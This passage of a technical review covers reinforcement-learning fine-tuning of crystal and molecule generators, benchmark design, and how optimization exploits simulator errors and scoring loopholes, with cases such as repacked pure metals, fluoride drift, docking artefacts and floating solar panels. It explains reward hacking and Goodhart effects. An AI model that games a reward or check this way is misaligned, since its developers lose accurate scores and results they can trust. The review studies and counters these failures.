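One fewer repeat would raise the reward for A₃B from 0.50 to 1.15, while moving A₃B down to the hull would raise it only to 0.53. Once a crystal is close to the hull, the reward depends much more on novelty and variety than on the last 50 meV.

A crystal has no influence on the update if fewer than 12 known phases lie on or very near the hull for its elements, because a comparison with so few competitors gives little information. A₃B would fall under this rule if A, B and AB were the only known phases. Crystals made of a single element get the lowest stability score. So do crystals that appear to lie more than 0.1 eV per atom below the hull, because an error in the potential is more likely than a discovery. These rules are among the revisions that Prakash and colleagues made when the generator exploited earlier rewards.

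### From reward to update

The update uses group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that researchers first applied to language models solving mathematics problems. It subtracts the group's average reward, as in the example of Cai and colleagues, and then divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is called the advantage, and a group here is the 16 crystals from one starting point:

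Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

If A₃B earns 0.50 in a group with a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.40, its advantage is 0.75, and the update makes the choices that led to it more likely. If the group's mean were 0.90 with the same standard deviation, the advantage would be −1, and the update would make those choices less likely. GRPO uses the group average as the expected reward, whereas older methods often train a second neural network to estimate it.

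The size of the change depends on the ratio q between the new and old probability of each choice. If the generator picked iron for one atom with a probability of 0.10, and the updated generator would pick it with a probability of 0.11, then q is 1.1. Training maximizes

min(q Â, clip(q, 0.8, 1.2) Â),

where "clip" keeps q between 0.8 and 1.2. For a crystal with a positive advantage, raising the probability of iron beyond 0.12 earns nothing more, so one lucky batch cannot change the generator too much. The training procedure uses each batch three times and then discards it.

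A further penalty grows as the generator moves away from its pretrained version. Cao and Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning for Materials Design*, use a similar penalty and give the ideal result of training with it:

p*(x) = p_base(x) exp(r(x)/τ) / Z.

Here p_base(x) is the pretrained model's probability of producing crystal x, τ sets the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Cao and Wang set the reward to minus the energy above the hull and τ to 0.1. A crystal that is 0.1 eV per atom lower in energy therefore becomes about 2.7 times more likely relative to the others. One limit of the method is that a crystal the pretrained model would almost never propose stays rare unless its reward is very high.

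### What LeMat-GenBench counts

Researchers usually judge crystal generators by the share of their output that is stable, unique and novel (SUN). A looser version, mSUN, accepts crystals within 0.1 eV per atom of the hull. Studies used to measure both in different ways, which made their results hard to compare. *LeMat-GenBench* (Betala, Gleason and colleagues, 2025) proposed a common test on 2,500 crystals from each model.

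The test first discards crystals with impossible features, such as atoms less than 0.7 Å apart or charges that cannot balance. The potentials UMA, MACE and Orb then each estimate the energy above the hull, using a hull built from the potential's own energies so that its systematic errors partly cancel. Using its own hull raised UMA's F1 score from 0.67 to 0.83 for finding crystals within 0.01 eV per atom of the DFT hull. A crystal counts as novel if it is missing from LeMat-Bulk, a collection of about 5 million structures that also supplies the competing phases for the hulls.

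Betala and colleagues tested 12 generators, and none reached 1% on SUN. Microsoft's MatterGen had the highest mSUN score, 15.8%. A simple program scored 14.1% by putting random charge-balanced combinations of elements into known crystal types and keeping those that an early learned potential placed near the hull. A generator can therefore score in the low teens on mSUN without having learned much chemistry.

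### What the training gained

Prakash and colleagues compared the trained generator with the pretrained one and with two controls:

| Method | mSUN | SUN crystals out of 2,500 | Passed the structural checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained generator | 13.4% | 8 | 94.1% |
| Best 2,500 of 47,795 pretrained samples | 7.7% | 72 | 97.9% |
| Training with the elements frozen | 9.8% | 9 | 93.5% |
| Full training | 45.5% | 7 | 69.8% |

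Training raised mSUN substantially, even though 30% of the trained generator's crystals failed the structural checks. All of the gain was in crystals slightly above the hull, as the formula would suggest, because it gives so little extra credit for the last few tens of meV. The number of new crystals on the hull was 8 before training and 7 after.

The second row shows the result of generating many crystals and keeping the best instead of training the generator further. The score was low because the selection ranked crystals only by stability, so only 11.5% of those it picked were novel. This is not a strong test of selection in general. A selection that also checked novelty could probably have filled most of the 2,500 places, since at the pretrained generator's rate of 13.4%, a pool of 47,795 would contain roughly 6,400 crystals that met the mSUN criteria. The advantage of training is that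 it raises the rate for every crystal the generator makes afterwards.

In the run with frozen elements, the generator could change only the positions of the atoms and the shape of the cell. Its score fell below that of the pretrained generator, which suggests that most of the gain came from choosing better combinations of elements. This control is imperfect because the run also left out the rewards for novelty and diversity. *Open Materials Generation with Inference-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also applies RL to the same generator with a fixed composition, but its goal is to find the most stable structure of a given compound, and it reports that RL lowers the energies.

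Training also changed the chemistry of the generated crystals. The average formation energy of the valid ones rose from −0.73 to −0.06 eV per atom, a value typical of alloys. The crystals the team checked with DFT include Li₅Zn, ErMg₉Y and Nd₈TmY. When metals are chemically similar, many arrangements of their atoms have nearly the same energy, so a crystal made of them can easily fall within 0.1 eV of the hull. Such metals are also prone to site disorder, so the predicted ordered crystal may never form.

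### When the reward and the test share parts

UMA supplied the stability score during training, and it is also one of the three potentials in the benchmark, where two of the three must agree. The reward and the benchmark use hulls from the same reference data. The reward also gives credit for uniqueness and novelty, the other two parts of mSUN. A high benchmark score therefore partly reflects that the training worked as designed, and the benchmark cannot reveal an error that it shares with the reward.

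Prakash and colleagues measured part of this effect. In an earlier run without the reward term for novelty and uniqueness, mSUN reached 39.3%, so about 80% of the gain did not depend on rewarding those two qualities directly. The novelty test is also harder in the benchmark than in training, because the benchmark compares crystals with about 5 million structures, while training compared them only with MP-20.

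The stability score needs an outside check, and DFT was the only one that neither the reward nor the benchmark used. DFT agreed on 63 of 67 crystals from several versions of the generator, including 20 of 22 from the final version. These checks used PBE and a hull built from the same kind of data, so they can reveal UMA's errors but not PBE's errors or competing phases that nobody has calculated.

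### Other ways to put a simulator in the loop

Chemeleon2, from Imperial College London, is the most similar to this work. In *Guiding Generative Models to Uncover Diverse and Novel Crystals via Reinforcement Learning*, Park and Walsh (2025) compress each crystal into a short list of numbers and train a generator on those numbers. A separate network, which stays fixed during RL, turns the numbers back into atoms. The reward adds up creativity, stability and two kinds of diversity. A learned potential scores each crystal without relaxing it. Each group contains only crystals with the same number of atoms, because comparing crystals of all sizes made the updates noisier. Without the diversity terms, the generator produced slight variations on nearly one composition.

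Training raised Chemeleon2's mSUN score from 15.9% to 61.3%. The 61.3% is not directly comparable with OMatG's 45.5%, because Park and Walsh measured stability with the same procedure they used for the reward and checked novelty only against the training data. On LeMat-GenBench, a released Chemeleon2 model trained on the smaller MP-20 set scored 36.6%.

Prakash and colleagues also swapped the rewards of the two systems. Their own reward raised Chemeleon2 from 36.6% to 43.7%, while Chemeleon2's reward brought OMatG to only 18.6%. Chemeleon2's reward probably did worse because it rescales every term to run from 0 to 1 within each batch, so small differences in diversity count as much as large differences in energy. Only about 30% of OMatG's learning signal came from the energy. Each result comes from a single run, but how the terms are weighted seems to matter about as much as the choice of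 generator.

CrystalFormer, the generator that Cao and Wang train, works more like a language model. It writes a crystal as a sequence that gives the symmetry, then the element and position of each distinct atom, then the size of the cell. The reward is the negative of the energy above the hull, calculated with Orb. Training raised the share of crystals within 0.1 eV per atom of the hull from 44.7% to 73.4%, while relaxing the original model's crystals raised it only to 57.8%. The share that was also unique and novel rose from 15.3% to 21.6%. Retraining the model on its own best crystals, without RL, reached 18.3%, so RL added about three percentage points. These tests also used Orb for scoring.

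MatInvent filters crystals for stability and rewards a useful property. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating inverse materials design using generative diffusion models with reinforcement learning*, relax MatterGen's proposals with a learned potential and discard any that are unstable, duplicated or already known. They then calculate the target property for a random sample of the rest and train on the half with the highest rewards, plus some good crystals from earlier rounds. This keeps the number of slow calculations low enough to use DFT as the reward. Training for a band gap of 3.0 eV took 1,600 DFT calculations, while MatterGen's usual method needed 42,000 labelled examples. For strong magnets, the corresponding numbers were 1,600 and 605,000.

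The benefit in finished candidates varied between targets. With 250 DFT calculations for testing, Chen and colleagues found 43 suitable crystals with the target band gap, compared with 11 for the usual method. For magnets the counts were 27 and 23. They also used neural-network predictions as the reward in a search for insulators with a wide band gap and a high dielectric constant. DFT confirmed the band gap for more than 95% of the 200 crystals they tested but the dielectric constant for only about 20%, probably because the network that predicted it was inaccurate. Only 17 of the 200 met every target.

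*CrystalGym* (Govindarajan, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) runs DFT on every crystal the agent proposes. To limit the computation, it uses cubic crystals of 4 to 8 atoms with a fixed cell and atomic positions, and skips relaxation. The agent only chooses the elements, one atom at a time. DFT then calculates the density, band gap or stiffness, and the reward depends on how close the result is to a target. For band gaps, the reward is exp(−(p − p̂)²), where p is the calculated gap and p̂ the target, or −1 if the calculation fails.

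None of the four standard RL algorithms tested solved every task. Density was easy and band gaps were hard, partly because many calculations failed and many others gave a gap of zero. With a target of 1.12 eV, a metal, which has no gap, earns exp(−1.12²), or about 0.29, while a failed calculation earns −1. PPO learned to avoid failed calculations but then converged on metals.

Govindarajan and colleagues also trained a language model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, on these rewards. It learned to reach a target density for a single crystal type, though not always well. When trained on five types together, it learned nothing useful, even after 10,000 attempts. The training method probably contributed, because it updated the model after each crystal and used the raw reward as the advantage, without comparing it to the rewards for a group of crystals. A run of failed calculations therefore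 made the model less likely to repeat whatever it had just generated.

PLaID++, a language model trained with RL, writes crystals as text. In LeMat-GenBench, it produced 22 stable, unique and novel (SUN) crystals out of 2,500, the most of the 12 generators that Betala and colleagues tested. But only 24% of its output was novel, compared with 70.5% for MatterGen, and 7.8% was metastable, unique and novel (mSUN).

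### Rewards for molecules

Researchers used RL to design molecules before they used it for crystals. The usual generator is a language model that writes molecules as text strings. Chen and colleagues adapted the reuse of good examples and the penalty for repetition from molecular design. The main difficulty is choosing a simulation that is both fast and informative.

Docking is the fastest option for drugs. A docking program tries many positions of a molecule in a protein's pocket, usually holding the protein rigid, and scores each fit with a simple formula. This can take seconds per molecule, which suits a training run with tens of thousands of proposals. But docking leaves out most of the motion that free energy calculations include, so its score is only a rough guide to how strongly a molecule binds.

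Binding free energy calculations are more accurate but much slower. At about 12 GPU-hours per comparison, 48,000 checks would take 576,000 GPU-hours, or nearly $3 million at $5 an hour. Even MatInvent's budget of about 1,000 property calculations per target would take 12,000 GPU-hours. Because a generator proposes varied molecules, they would usually need absolute calculations rather than comparisons. If the molecules in a group differ by less than 1.5 kcal/mol, the spread between repeated runs, their advantages mostly reflect noise. It takes less compute to simulate a few hundred molecules, train a fast predictor on the results and use its predictions as the reward, but this adds the predictor's errors to those of the simulation.

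Quantum chemistry can score a molecule while an agent builds it atom by atom. The reward for each new atom is the energy released when it joins:

r = E(molecule so far) + E(new atom) − E(new molecule).

The sum of these rewards over all the steps equals the energy needed to split the finished molecule into separate atoms. An agent that maximized this total would favour large molecules with strong bonds, whether or not they were useful. Rewarding formation energy in crystals causes a similar problem. Quantum calculations work better as rewards when they measure a difference that matters for the intended use, such as a reaction barrier or the energy needed to remove an electron.

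## How does optimization exploit a simulator's errors?

A search for the best score finds good candidates, but it also finds candidates whose scores are better than they should be. In one training run by Prakash and colleagues, 53.5% of the crystals that counted as successes on the benchmark were pure elements packed in unusual ways, such as magnesium in a structure it does not normally adopt. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward without achieving what its designers wanted. A milder version appears even without training, whenever somebody scores many candidates and keeps the best.

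### Selection alone

Suppose each candidate's score S is its true quality V plus an error X:

S = V + X.

Suppose also that V and X are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero with the same standard deviation σ. Nothing then distinguishes the two parts, so each accounts for half of any given score on average. A candidate that scores 4σ has an expected true quality of 2σ. If the standard deviations differ, the expected quality is

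E[V | S = s] = s · σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²).

A larger search produces higher scores. The best of 1,000 draws from a bell curve lies about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean on average, and the best of a million lies about 4.9 above it. The standard deviation of S is √2 σ, which gives these results:

| Candidates | Best score | True quality of that candidate | Best true quality in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
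| 1,000 | 4.6σ | 2.3σ | 3.2σ |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9σ | 3.4σ | 4.9σ |

Suppose the true energies in a pool of candidate crystals are centred on 200 meV per atom above the hull of known phases, and that both the energies and the calculation's errors have a standard deviation of 70 meV. The best-scoring of 1,000 candidates would appear to lie 121 meV below the hull but would really lie about 40 meV above it. The best-scoring of a million would appear to lie 281 meV below the hull and would really lie about 40 meV below it. The larger search would find a better crystal, but the calculation would overstate its stability by 240 meV, compared with 160 meV for the smaller search.

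More accurate calculations quickly reduce the error's share, because that share depends on the square of the error's size. Halving σ_X cuts the share from 50% to 20%.

A researcher can also correct the scores with the formula, which helps when σ_X varies with chemistry but doesn't change the ranking when σ_X is the same for every candidate. Suppose one crystal scores 300 meV better than the pool's average with a σ_X of 70 meV, and another scores 250 meV better with a σ_X of 30 meV. The formula gives expected true values of 150 and 211 meV, so the second is the better choice.

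### Errors with heavy tails

True quality keeps improving in this example because a bell curve makes very large errors almost impossible. A candidate that scores 10σ is about 70 billion times as likely to have a quality of 5σ and an error of 5σ as to have average quality and an error of 10σ.

Now suppose that the chance of an error falls only slowly with its size, so that an error above x standard deviations (σ) has probability 1/x³. One in 1,000 average candidates then has an error above 10σ, while only about two candidates in a billion have both a quality and an error above 5σ. Almost every candidate with a score of 10σ is therefore an ordinary one with a very large error.

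Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version of this. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential. If the error is heavy-tailed enough and the tail of true quality is much lighter, then

E[V | V + X ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞.

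When the simulator's error has a heavy enough tail, the candidates that pass a very high threshold are no better on average than the whole pool. Moderate selection still helps, so the average true quality of the selected candidates first rises with the threshold and then falls back. If the tail of the error falls faster than any exponential, and quality has no upper limit, their average true quality rises without limit as the threshold rises.

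Both results assume that error and quality are independent. Kwa and colleagues say this seems not to hold in practice, and it doesn't hold for DFT, where errors depend on chemistry. The quality of real materials also has an upper limit.

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models for language, and both looked light-tailed. The DFT checks by Prakash and colleagues suggest that learned potentials can have heavier-tailed errors. Over 67 crystals, UMA differed from DFT by an average of 16 meV per atom, but two of the differences were above 160 meV. If the differences followed a bell curve, one that large would occur less than once in a trillion crystals.

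One of the two, Mg₂Yb₄, had the best score of all 67. UMA placed it 12 meV per atom below the hull, the only negative value, but DFT placed it 155 meV above. The gap may not be entirely due to UMA, because the databases behind the hull treat ytterbium's electrons in different ways.

A penalty for moving away from the pretrained model does not reliably prevent this failure. Kwa and colleagues measure the move by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Suppose a pretrained generator produces one faulty crystal with a probability of 10⁻⁸, and the trained generator produces it with a probability of 10⁻⁴. The divergence is only about

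10⁻⁴ × ln(10⁻⁴/10⁻⁸) ≈ 0.0009.

If a broken calculation gives one crystal in 10,000 a reward of 100,000, the average reward rises by about 10 even if the other crystals stay the same. Cao and Wang give a formula for the ideal result of training. With τ = 0.1, if the potential wrongly places a crystal 5 eV per atom below the hull, the formula multiplies that crystal's probability relative to one on the hull by e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. In practice, training can only reinforce crystals that the generator produces, which gives some protection.

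Capping the reward prevents runaway optimization, because a crystal with an absurd energy can't get a higher reward than a good one. It can still get the same reward, so a cap alone doesn't remove faulty crystals.

### What changes when the generator learns

Training a generator can make faulty scores more common, whereas selection draws from a fixed pool in which the pretrained model determines how common they are. If the potential makes large errors that raise the reward for some family of compounds, the generator produces more of that family in the next round. The potential's average error on ordinary crystals then no longer applies to the crystals being scored.

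Prakash and colleagues reported this kind of exploitation in their own project. Their earliest reward favoured crystals whose atoms moved little during relaxation. The generator learned to make crystals whose atoms hardly moved but whose energies were implausible, because the distance atoms move does not measure a crystal's stability.

They then rewarded low formation energy. Over 350 rounds, the share of crystals containing fluorine rose from 14% to 91%, and the share containing ytterbium rose from 1% to 73%. The median formation energy was −2.31 eV per atom, but the median energy above the hull was 1.08 eV per atom. Fluorides bind strongly, and the generator was making ones that would decompose into even more strongly bound fluorides.

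The next reward was based on the energy above the hull, and it rose without limit as a crystal's energy fell further below the hull. The generator shifted to a narrow family of lithium–oxygen compositions that UMA predicted to lie far below the hull. Prakash and colleagues attribute these predictions to errors in the potential and to the small number of known competing phases. They stopped the generator from exploiting this by giving every crystal on or below the hull the same stability score of zero. The drawback is that a real discovery well below the hull scores no better than a crystal that only just reaches it.

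With that limit in place, the generator drifted to other chemical systems with few known phases, where a value near zero is easy to reach. Most were compounds of oxygen or fluorine with one other element. The share of crystals containing fluorine rose from 11% to 59% over 750 rounds. A penalty for departing from the pretrained model's choice of elements did not stop the drift. In a test on separate samples, the fluorine share still rose from 12% to 60%.

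The team therefore added the rule that ignores crystals whose hulls have fewer than 12 known phases, and the fluorine share in the separate samples fell to 7%. This rule wastes computing time, because about a fifth of the crystals in the final run had no effect on the updates. It also doesn't encourage the generator to explore the chemical systems that researchers know least about, where many new compounds may remain to be found.

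Ignoring these crystals created another loophole, because the generator was never penalized for making them. Their share rose from 19% to 58% during training, and almost all of the increase came from single elements in new packings. A single element has very few known phases, so the rule always applied to its crystals. The benchmark counted them as new because no known structure matched them, and as metastable because many packings of a metal have similar energies.

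The training created this behaviour rather than amplifying it. A second generator, pretrained on a database about 20 times larger, made no such crystals among the successes in a sample of 1,000. After training with the same kind of reward, it made 104. Comparing the original generator's crystals in groups of 32 instead of 16, with the same total number of crystals, raised its count from 253 to 307 per 1,000.

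Giving every single-element crystal the lowest stability score closed the gap. The table compares four generators on the benchmark, with 2,500 crystals each. A hull counts as well-charted if it has at least 12 known phases on or near it. The last column is calculated from the published shares.

| Generator | Counted as mSUN | Single elements | Compounds | mSUN on well-charted hulls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
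| Pretrained | 336 | 7 | 329 | 263 |
| Trained, ignoring poorly charted hulls | 939 | 502 | 437 | 344 |
| Trained, penalizing all poorly charted hulls | 841 | 1 | 840 | 811 |
| Trained, ignoring poorly charted hulls but penalizing single elements | 1,138 | 4 | 1,134 | 871 |

The rule against single elements prevents the generator from finding a new form of a pure element, but it had few other drawbacks. The number of compounds more than doubled, probably because the generator no longer kept repacking metals. The stricter option of penalizing every crystal on a poorly charted hull also removed the exploit, but it produced 294 fewer compounds than the final reward. It had only 60 fewer successes on well-charted hulls, so most of the loss was in crystals whose stability nobody can yet judge.

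Choosing between the two generators by benchmark score alone would have meant keeping the one that repacked metals. In an earlier pair of runs, without the reward for novelty and uniqueness, the rule against single elements lowered mSUN from 42.5% to 39.3%, while the number of compounds rose from 535 to 962.

The final reward combines stability, novelty and diversity mostly by adding them, so good results on some can offset a poor result on another. *CRYSTAL*, a method for training language models to write crystals, multiplies its objectives instead, because training on only one or two of them tends to make another collapse. Suppose four objectives each run from 0 to 1, and one crystal scores 1, 1, 1 and 0 while another scores 0.7 on all four. Adding the scores favors the first crystal, 3.0 to 2.8, but multiplying them favors the second, 0.24 to 0. Multiplying does not help when the simulator's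 errors make every score look good, as they did for the repacked metals.

### Very large docking screens

Docking programs are easier to exploit than quantum calculations because their formulas are simpler. *What Are LLM Agents Actually Learning on Low-Budget Molecular Optimization Benchmarks?* (2026) found that in AutoDock Vina, a widely used free docking program, adding a single chlorine atom, bromine atom or CF₃ group to a ring often improved a molecule's score by 0.5 to 1.5 kcal/mol, because the formula favours larger and oilier molecules. With 30 docking runs per task, a program that made random changes of this kind improved the score by 1.11 kcal/mol on average, compared with 0.81 for a language-model agent. If the score were a true binding energy, an improvement of 1.11 kcal/mol would correspond to binding about six times stronger.

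Drug researchers met the selection problem at a much larger scale when they began to dock libraries of molecules that suppliers can make to order. These libraries grew from 3.5 million molecules in 2016 to more than 29 billion by 2023. *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries* (Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet, 2023) docked hundreds of millions to billions of molecules against three receptors and examined the results for random subsets of each library. The scores of the top 5,000 molecules improved steadily with each tenfold increase in library size. The very best score improved faster than the rest, a warning sign that errors in the docking scores might be inflating it.

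The molecules at the very top ranked there because of errors in the scoring, not because they fit the receptors unusually well. The formula underestimated the energy of some molecules' strained shapes and the energy needed to remove the water around others. Other molecules had incorrect charges or were in the wrong tautomer, a form of the molecule with a hydrogen atom in a different place. When the team docked 1.3 billion molecules against the σ2 receptor, more than 98% of the top 100 were wrong tautomers. Such artefacts had almost disappeared below about rank 100,000.

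Lyu and colleagues explain the pattern with a calculation. Suppose 0.001% of molecules have a badly wrong score that puts them at the top. A library of one million contains 10 of them, so they make up 10% of the top 100. A library of one billion contains 10,000, and they fill the top 100. A small test before the screen would probably miss them because they are rare. The type of error also changes from one protein to another, so fixing one fault in the formula does not prevent others.

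One proposed remedy is to test molecules from a wider range of ranks. Instead of testing the top 100, a team would test 20 from the top 100, 20 from ranks 101 to 1,000, and so on down to rank one million. In simulations of large libraries, this cut the share of artefacts from 100% to between 25 and 50%. It works because a screen of a billion molecules has hundreds of thousands with nearly equal scores, so molecules further down the list score almost as well as those at the top.

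*Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024) looked for artefacts by rescoring the top molecules with a different method, because a molecule that benefits from a fault in one formula is unlikely to benefit from the same fault in another. The main test, described in the Practical Fragments blog post *Catching virtual cheaters* (2024), used AmpC, a bacterial enzyme that breaks down antibiotics. The team chose 128 untested molecules with very high docking scores and rescored them with FACTS, which approximates the effect of water differently. FACTS flagged 39 as suspicious. When the team made and tested all 128, none of the 39 was active, while 51 of the other 89 were.

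True hits have nevertheless become more common as libraries have grown. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) found twice the hit rate in a screen of 1.7 billion molecules against AmpC as in an earlier screen of 99 million. The earlier rate is uncertain because it comes from only 44 tested molecules, compared with 1,521 in the larger screen. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* also found more potent molecules in a library of 2.6 billion than in one of 7 million, but the result for the smaller library is similarly uncertain because it comes from only 34 tests.

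The largest of these tests is better controlled. In *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP*, Mailhot, Holland and colleagues (2026) searched a library of 13.2 billion molecules against AmpC. They compared 187 high-ranking molecules from this search with the 187 top-scoring molecules among those tested from the 1.7-billion screen. The larger library gave 27 inhibitors stronger than 13 micromolar, compared with 11 from the smaller one, and its best inhibitor was almost four times as potent as the smaller library's best.

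Mailhot and colleagues chose molecules from across roughly the top one in 250,000 of the list, not just the extreme top. They report that in earlier screens, hit rates peaked at around the top one in 100,000 and artefacts started to appear beyond the top one in a million. They also considered only negatively charged molecules, because AmpC binds almost nothing else. In the 1.7-billion-molecule screen, most of the few uncharged or positively charged molecules near the top had been artefacts.

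These results fit a mixture of the two kinds of error. Most docking errors are moderate, so a larger search finds better molecules, as in the bell-curve example. A few are enormous and dominate the last few ranks.

Steering a generator by a docking score carries the same risk. *LLM-to-Flow Distillation* (2026) compared generators that optimized a docking score with one trained on a language model's judgements, without that score. For two drug targets, the D2 dopamine receptor and the enzyme GSK3β, three other scoring programs all gave better scores to the molecules from the generator trained without the docking score. Nobody made the molecules, so this is only a comparison between programs.

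### Which exploits would a better simulator fix?

Optimization can exploit errors in the physics, gaps in the reference data and loopholes in the scoring code, but a better simulator fixes only the errors in the physics.

The docking artefacts are mostly errors of this kind, and more exact physics calculations detect most of them. In the AmpC test, absolute binding free energy calculations identified 37 of the 39 inactive molecules that FACTS had flagged, without rejecting any confirmed inhibitor. *Shape-Based Virtual Screening of a Billion-Compound Library Identifies Mycobacterial Lipoamide Dehydrogenase Inhibitors* reports a similar result for an enzyme of the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. Of 88 tested compounds, 6 were active, and docking scores could not separate them from the rest. Free energy calculations ranked all six in the top 12.

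A faster approximation with different faults can be more useful than a slower one. The AmpC team also tried GBMV, another approximate treatment of water that takes more computing time than FACTS, but it caught at most 24 of the 39 and wrongly flagged 9 real inhibitors.

More accurate physics does not fill gaps in the reference data. If nobody had calculated the energy of the invented compound AB, A₃B would appear stable even if its own energy were exact, because AB would be missing from the compounds it was compared with.

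Prakash and colleagues used DFT to check 21 crystals on poorly charted hulls. DFT and UMA differed by only 20 meV per atom on average and agreed on whether 19 of the crystals were metastable. This confirmed UMA's energies but didn't show that the crystals were stable, because the DFT hull was missing the same phases. The remedy is to calculate the missing competing phases. The number of known phases is only a rough guide to where this is necessary. LuPr₂Sm₅, for example, passed the 12-phase test on UMA's hull, but only four phases lay on or near its DFT hull.

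Even a perfect simulator would not have prevented the single-element exploit. The energies of the repacked metals were often accurate, and the mistake was counting a new arrangement of a known element as a new material. The evaluation code released with Microsoft's MatterGen has the same loophole. When Prakash and colleagues ran 20 of these crystals through it, it counted 16 as stable, unique and novel.

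The lithium–oxygen exploit belongs to more than one category because it combined an error in the potential with a small set of competing phases. More accurate energies would have removed the absurdly low values, but the generator could still have settled on the lithium–oxygen system because it had few competitors.

Loopholes can outnumber errors in the physics, as a search for solar-panel designs shows. *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (Brenner, Dorfman and Platt, 2026) used a language model to write programs that arrange panels in three dimensions, and a sunlight simulator to score them. The first successful designs collected about four times as much energy as a flat panel, but some of their panels floated in mid-air. The optics simulation allowed this because the score did not require panels to be attached to anything. A coding agent added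 a check that every panel connects to the ground through its neighbours.

The next designs used overlapping panels and slivers less than a millimetre wide. Rounding in the program's shadow test let light pass through solid material, so several panels could collect the same light. This was a fault in the simulator itself, which a more careful program would have prevented. After the team closed both loopholes, the best design with the same panel area as a human-designed open cube from 2012 collected 2.9% more energy than the cube.

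## How often do predicted crystals form when someone tries to make them?

Di Gianluca and colleagues tried to make 34 database compounds. Eight formed an ordered crystal of the right composition, and only three of those were entirely new. Success in earlier trials ranged from 0 of 15 compounds to 15 of 16, and a robotic laboratory in Berkeley initially reported 41 of 58. The rates differ partly because the teams counted successes differently and chose different kinds of compound.

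### How researchers tell whether the predicted crystal formed

A strict test requires that the predicted structure forms, with each element in its own positions in the crystal, and that nobody has reported the compound before.

Novelty is hard to check because no database lists every known compound. Di Gianluca and colleagues mostly relied on the databases' labels to screen out reported compounds. The Materials Project marks YSnCu as theoretical, even though the main database of experimental structures contains it. Only a later literature search found papers on this compound and two others from their list.

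Researchers usually identify which structure formed using powder X-ray diffraction. The layers of atoms in a crystal reflect X-rays strongly at certain angles, producing a pattern of sharp lines. The angles depend on the size and shape of the repeating cell, and the heights of the lines depend on which elements sit where. In Rietveld refinement, a program calculates the pattern for a proposed structure or mixture and adjusts details such as the cell's dimensions until the pattern matches the measurement as closely as possible.

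Site disorder is easy to miss because it may barely change the pattern. Suppose that two elements, A and B, share the positions of a simple lattice. If they alternate regularly, the pattern contains extra, weaker lines. If they are arranged at random, the extra lines vanish and the strong lines stay where they were. An atom scatters X-rays roughly in proportion to its number of electrons, Z, so for a perfectly alternating pair the extra lines have a relative strength of about

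[(Z_A − Z_B) / (Z_A + Z_B)]².

For copper (29 electrons) and palladium (46), this upper limit is 5%, which a good measurement can detect. For iron (26) and cobalt (27), it is 0.04%, which is too small to distinguish from noise. Di Gianluca and colleagues calculated the same upper limit for their two samples of aluminium, iron and cobalt, and the ordered and random models fitted both samples equally well. Neutron measurements could show which model is right, because iron scatters neutrons very differently from cobalt.

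The test works well when the elements differ enough. In ZrPt₅Si, a model with all three elements mixed at random gave one diffraction line only an eighth of its measured height, so the platinum must be ordered. In Hf₂MoIr, alternating molybdenum and iridium would produce a line 4% as strong as the strongest one. No line appeared at that angle, even after the sample was heated at 1000 °C for a week.

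Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that an ordered model can fit a diffraction pattern better than a disordered one without being right, because it usually has lower symmetry and therefore more adjustable parameters. They argue that anyone who claims a new material should show, as well as a close fit, that known compounds or mixtures of them explain the pattern less well.

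### What formed in the 34 samples

Di Gianluca and colleagues sorted the samples by what the best X-ray pattern of each one showed:

| Outcome | Samples |
|---|---|
| Structure that a database lists as the most stable one at that composition | 6 |
| Another ordered structure of the same composition, slightly above the hull | 2 |
| Disordered version of the predicted structure | 10 |
| Another disordered mixture | 1 |
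| Several other phases | 11 |
| Phases that the team could not identify | 4 |

The three new compounds are GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si. Each made up more than 90% of its sample by weight after a week at 1000 °C. The team had chosen GdPt₂Ge from the Open Quantum Materials Database (OQMD), but instead of the structure predicted there, it formed the one that another database, Alexandria, lists as the most stable.

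The other five ordered compounds fail the strict test. Three had been reported before. YCoSi₃ appeared in a 1974 paper without a structure, and the sample's structure was 8 meV per atom higher in energy than the predicted one. YAl₃Cu₂ formed with aluminium and copper mostly on their predicted positions, but chemists already knew the same structure type in that system at a different composition.

The results depended strongly on where the targets came from. The team drew up three lists of targets, and the counts below are derived from the published results.

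| Source of the targets | Tried | Formed an ordered structure | New compounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets of three elements with no known three-element compound | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Sets of three elements with exactly one | 16 | 3 | 3 |
| Compounds that a model predicted to be ordered | 8 | 5 | 0 |

All ten attempts to make predicted crystals from sets of elements with no known compound failed. These sets may have no known compounds because none form. Disorder may also explain the failures, since a model estimated a greater than 50% chance of disorder for nine of the ten.

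The databases disagreed about whether 14 of the targets were stable, and their values can differ greatly. Ti₂Pt₈Ge, which did not form, is 45 meV per atom below the hull in the Materials Project, 4 below it in OQMD and 103 above it in Alexandria. OQMD and Alexandria use the same competing phases for this compound, so at least one of their values must be wrong.

Some of the 26 failures may not be final. The team made 59 samples for the 34 compositions, and ScCrC₂ formed only on a second attempt. ZrPt₅Si made up 29% of its sample at first and 97% after a week at 1000 °C. Without that heating it would have counted as a failure, because a target had to be the largest phase. The team heated only eight samples this way, and none of the eleven that split into other phases was among them. The LaRuC₂ sample contained ruthenium metal and probably lanthanum hydroxide, which suggests that it had reacted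 with air or moisture.

### A filter found after the fact

Di Gianluca and colleagues looked for properties that distinguished the eight compounds that formed from those that did not. They found three criteria, none of which needs new DFT calculations. Readers can trace the steps below using the published values.

1. A neural network estimates from the chemical formula alone how likely two or more elements are to share a site. Keeping the targets with a probability below 0.2 leaves 17 of the 34.
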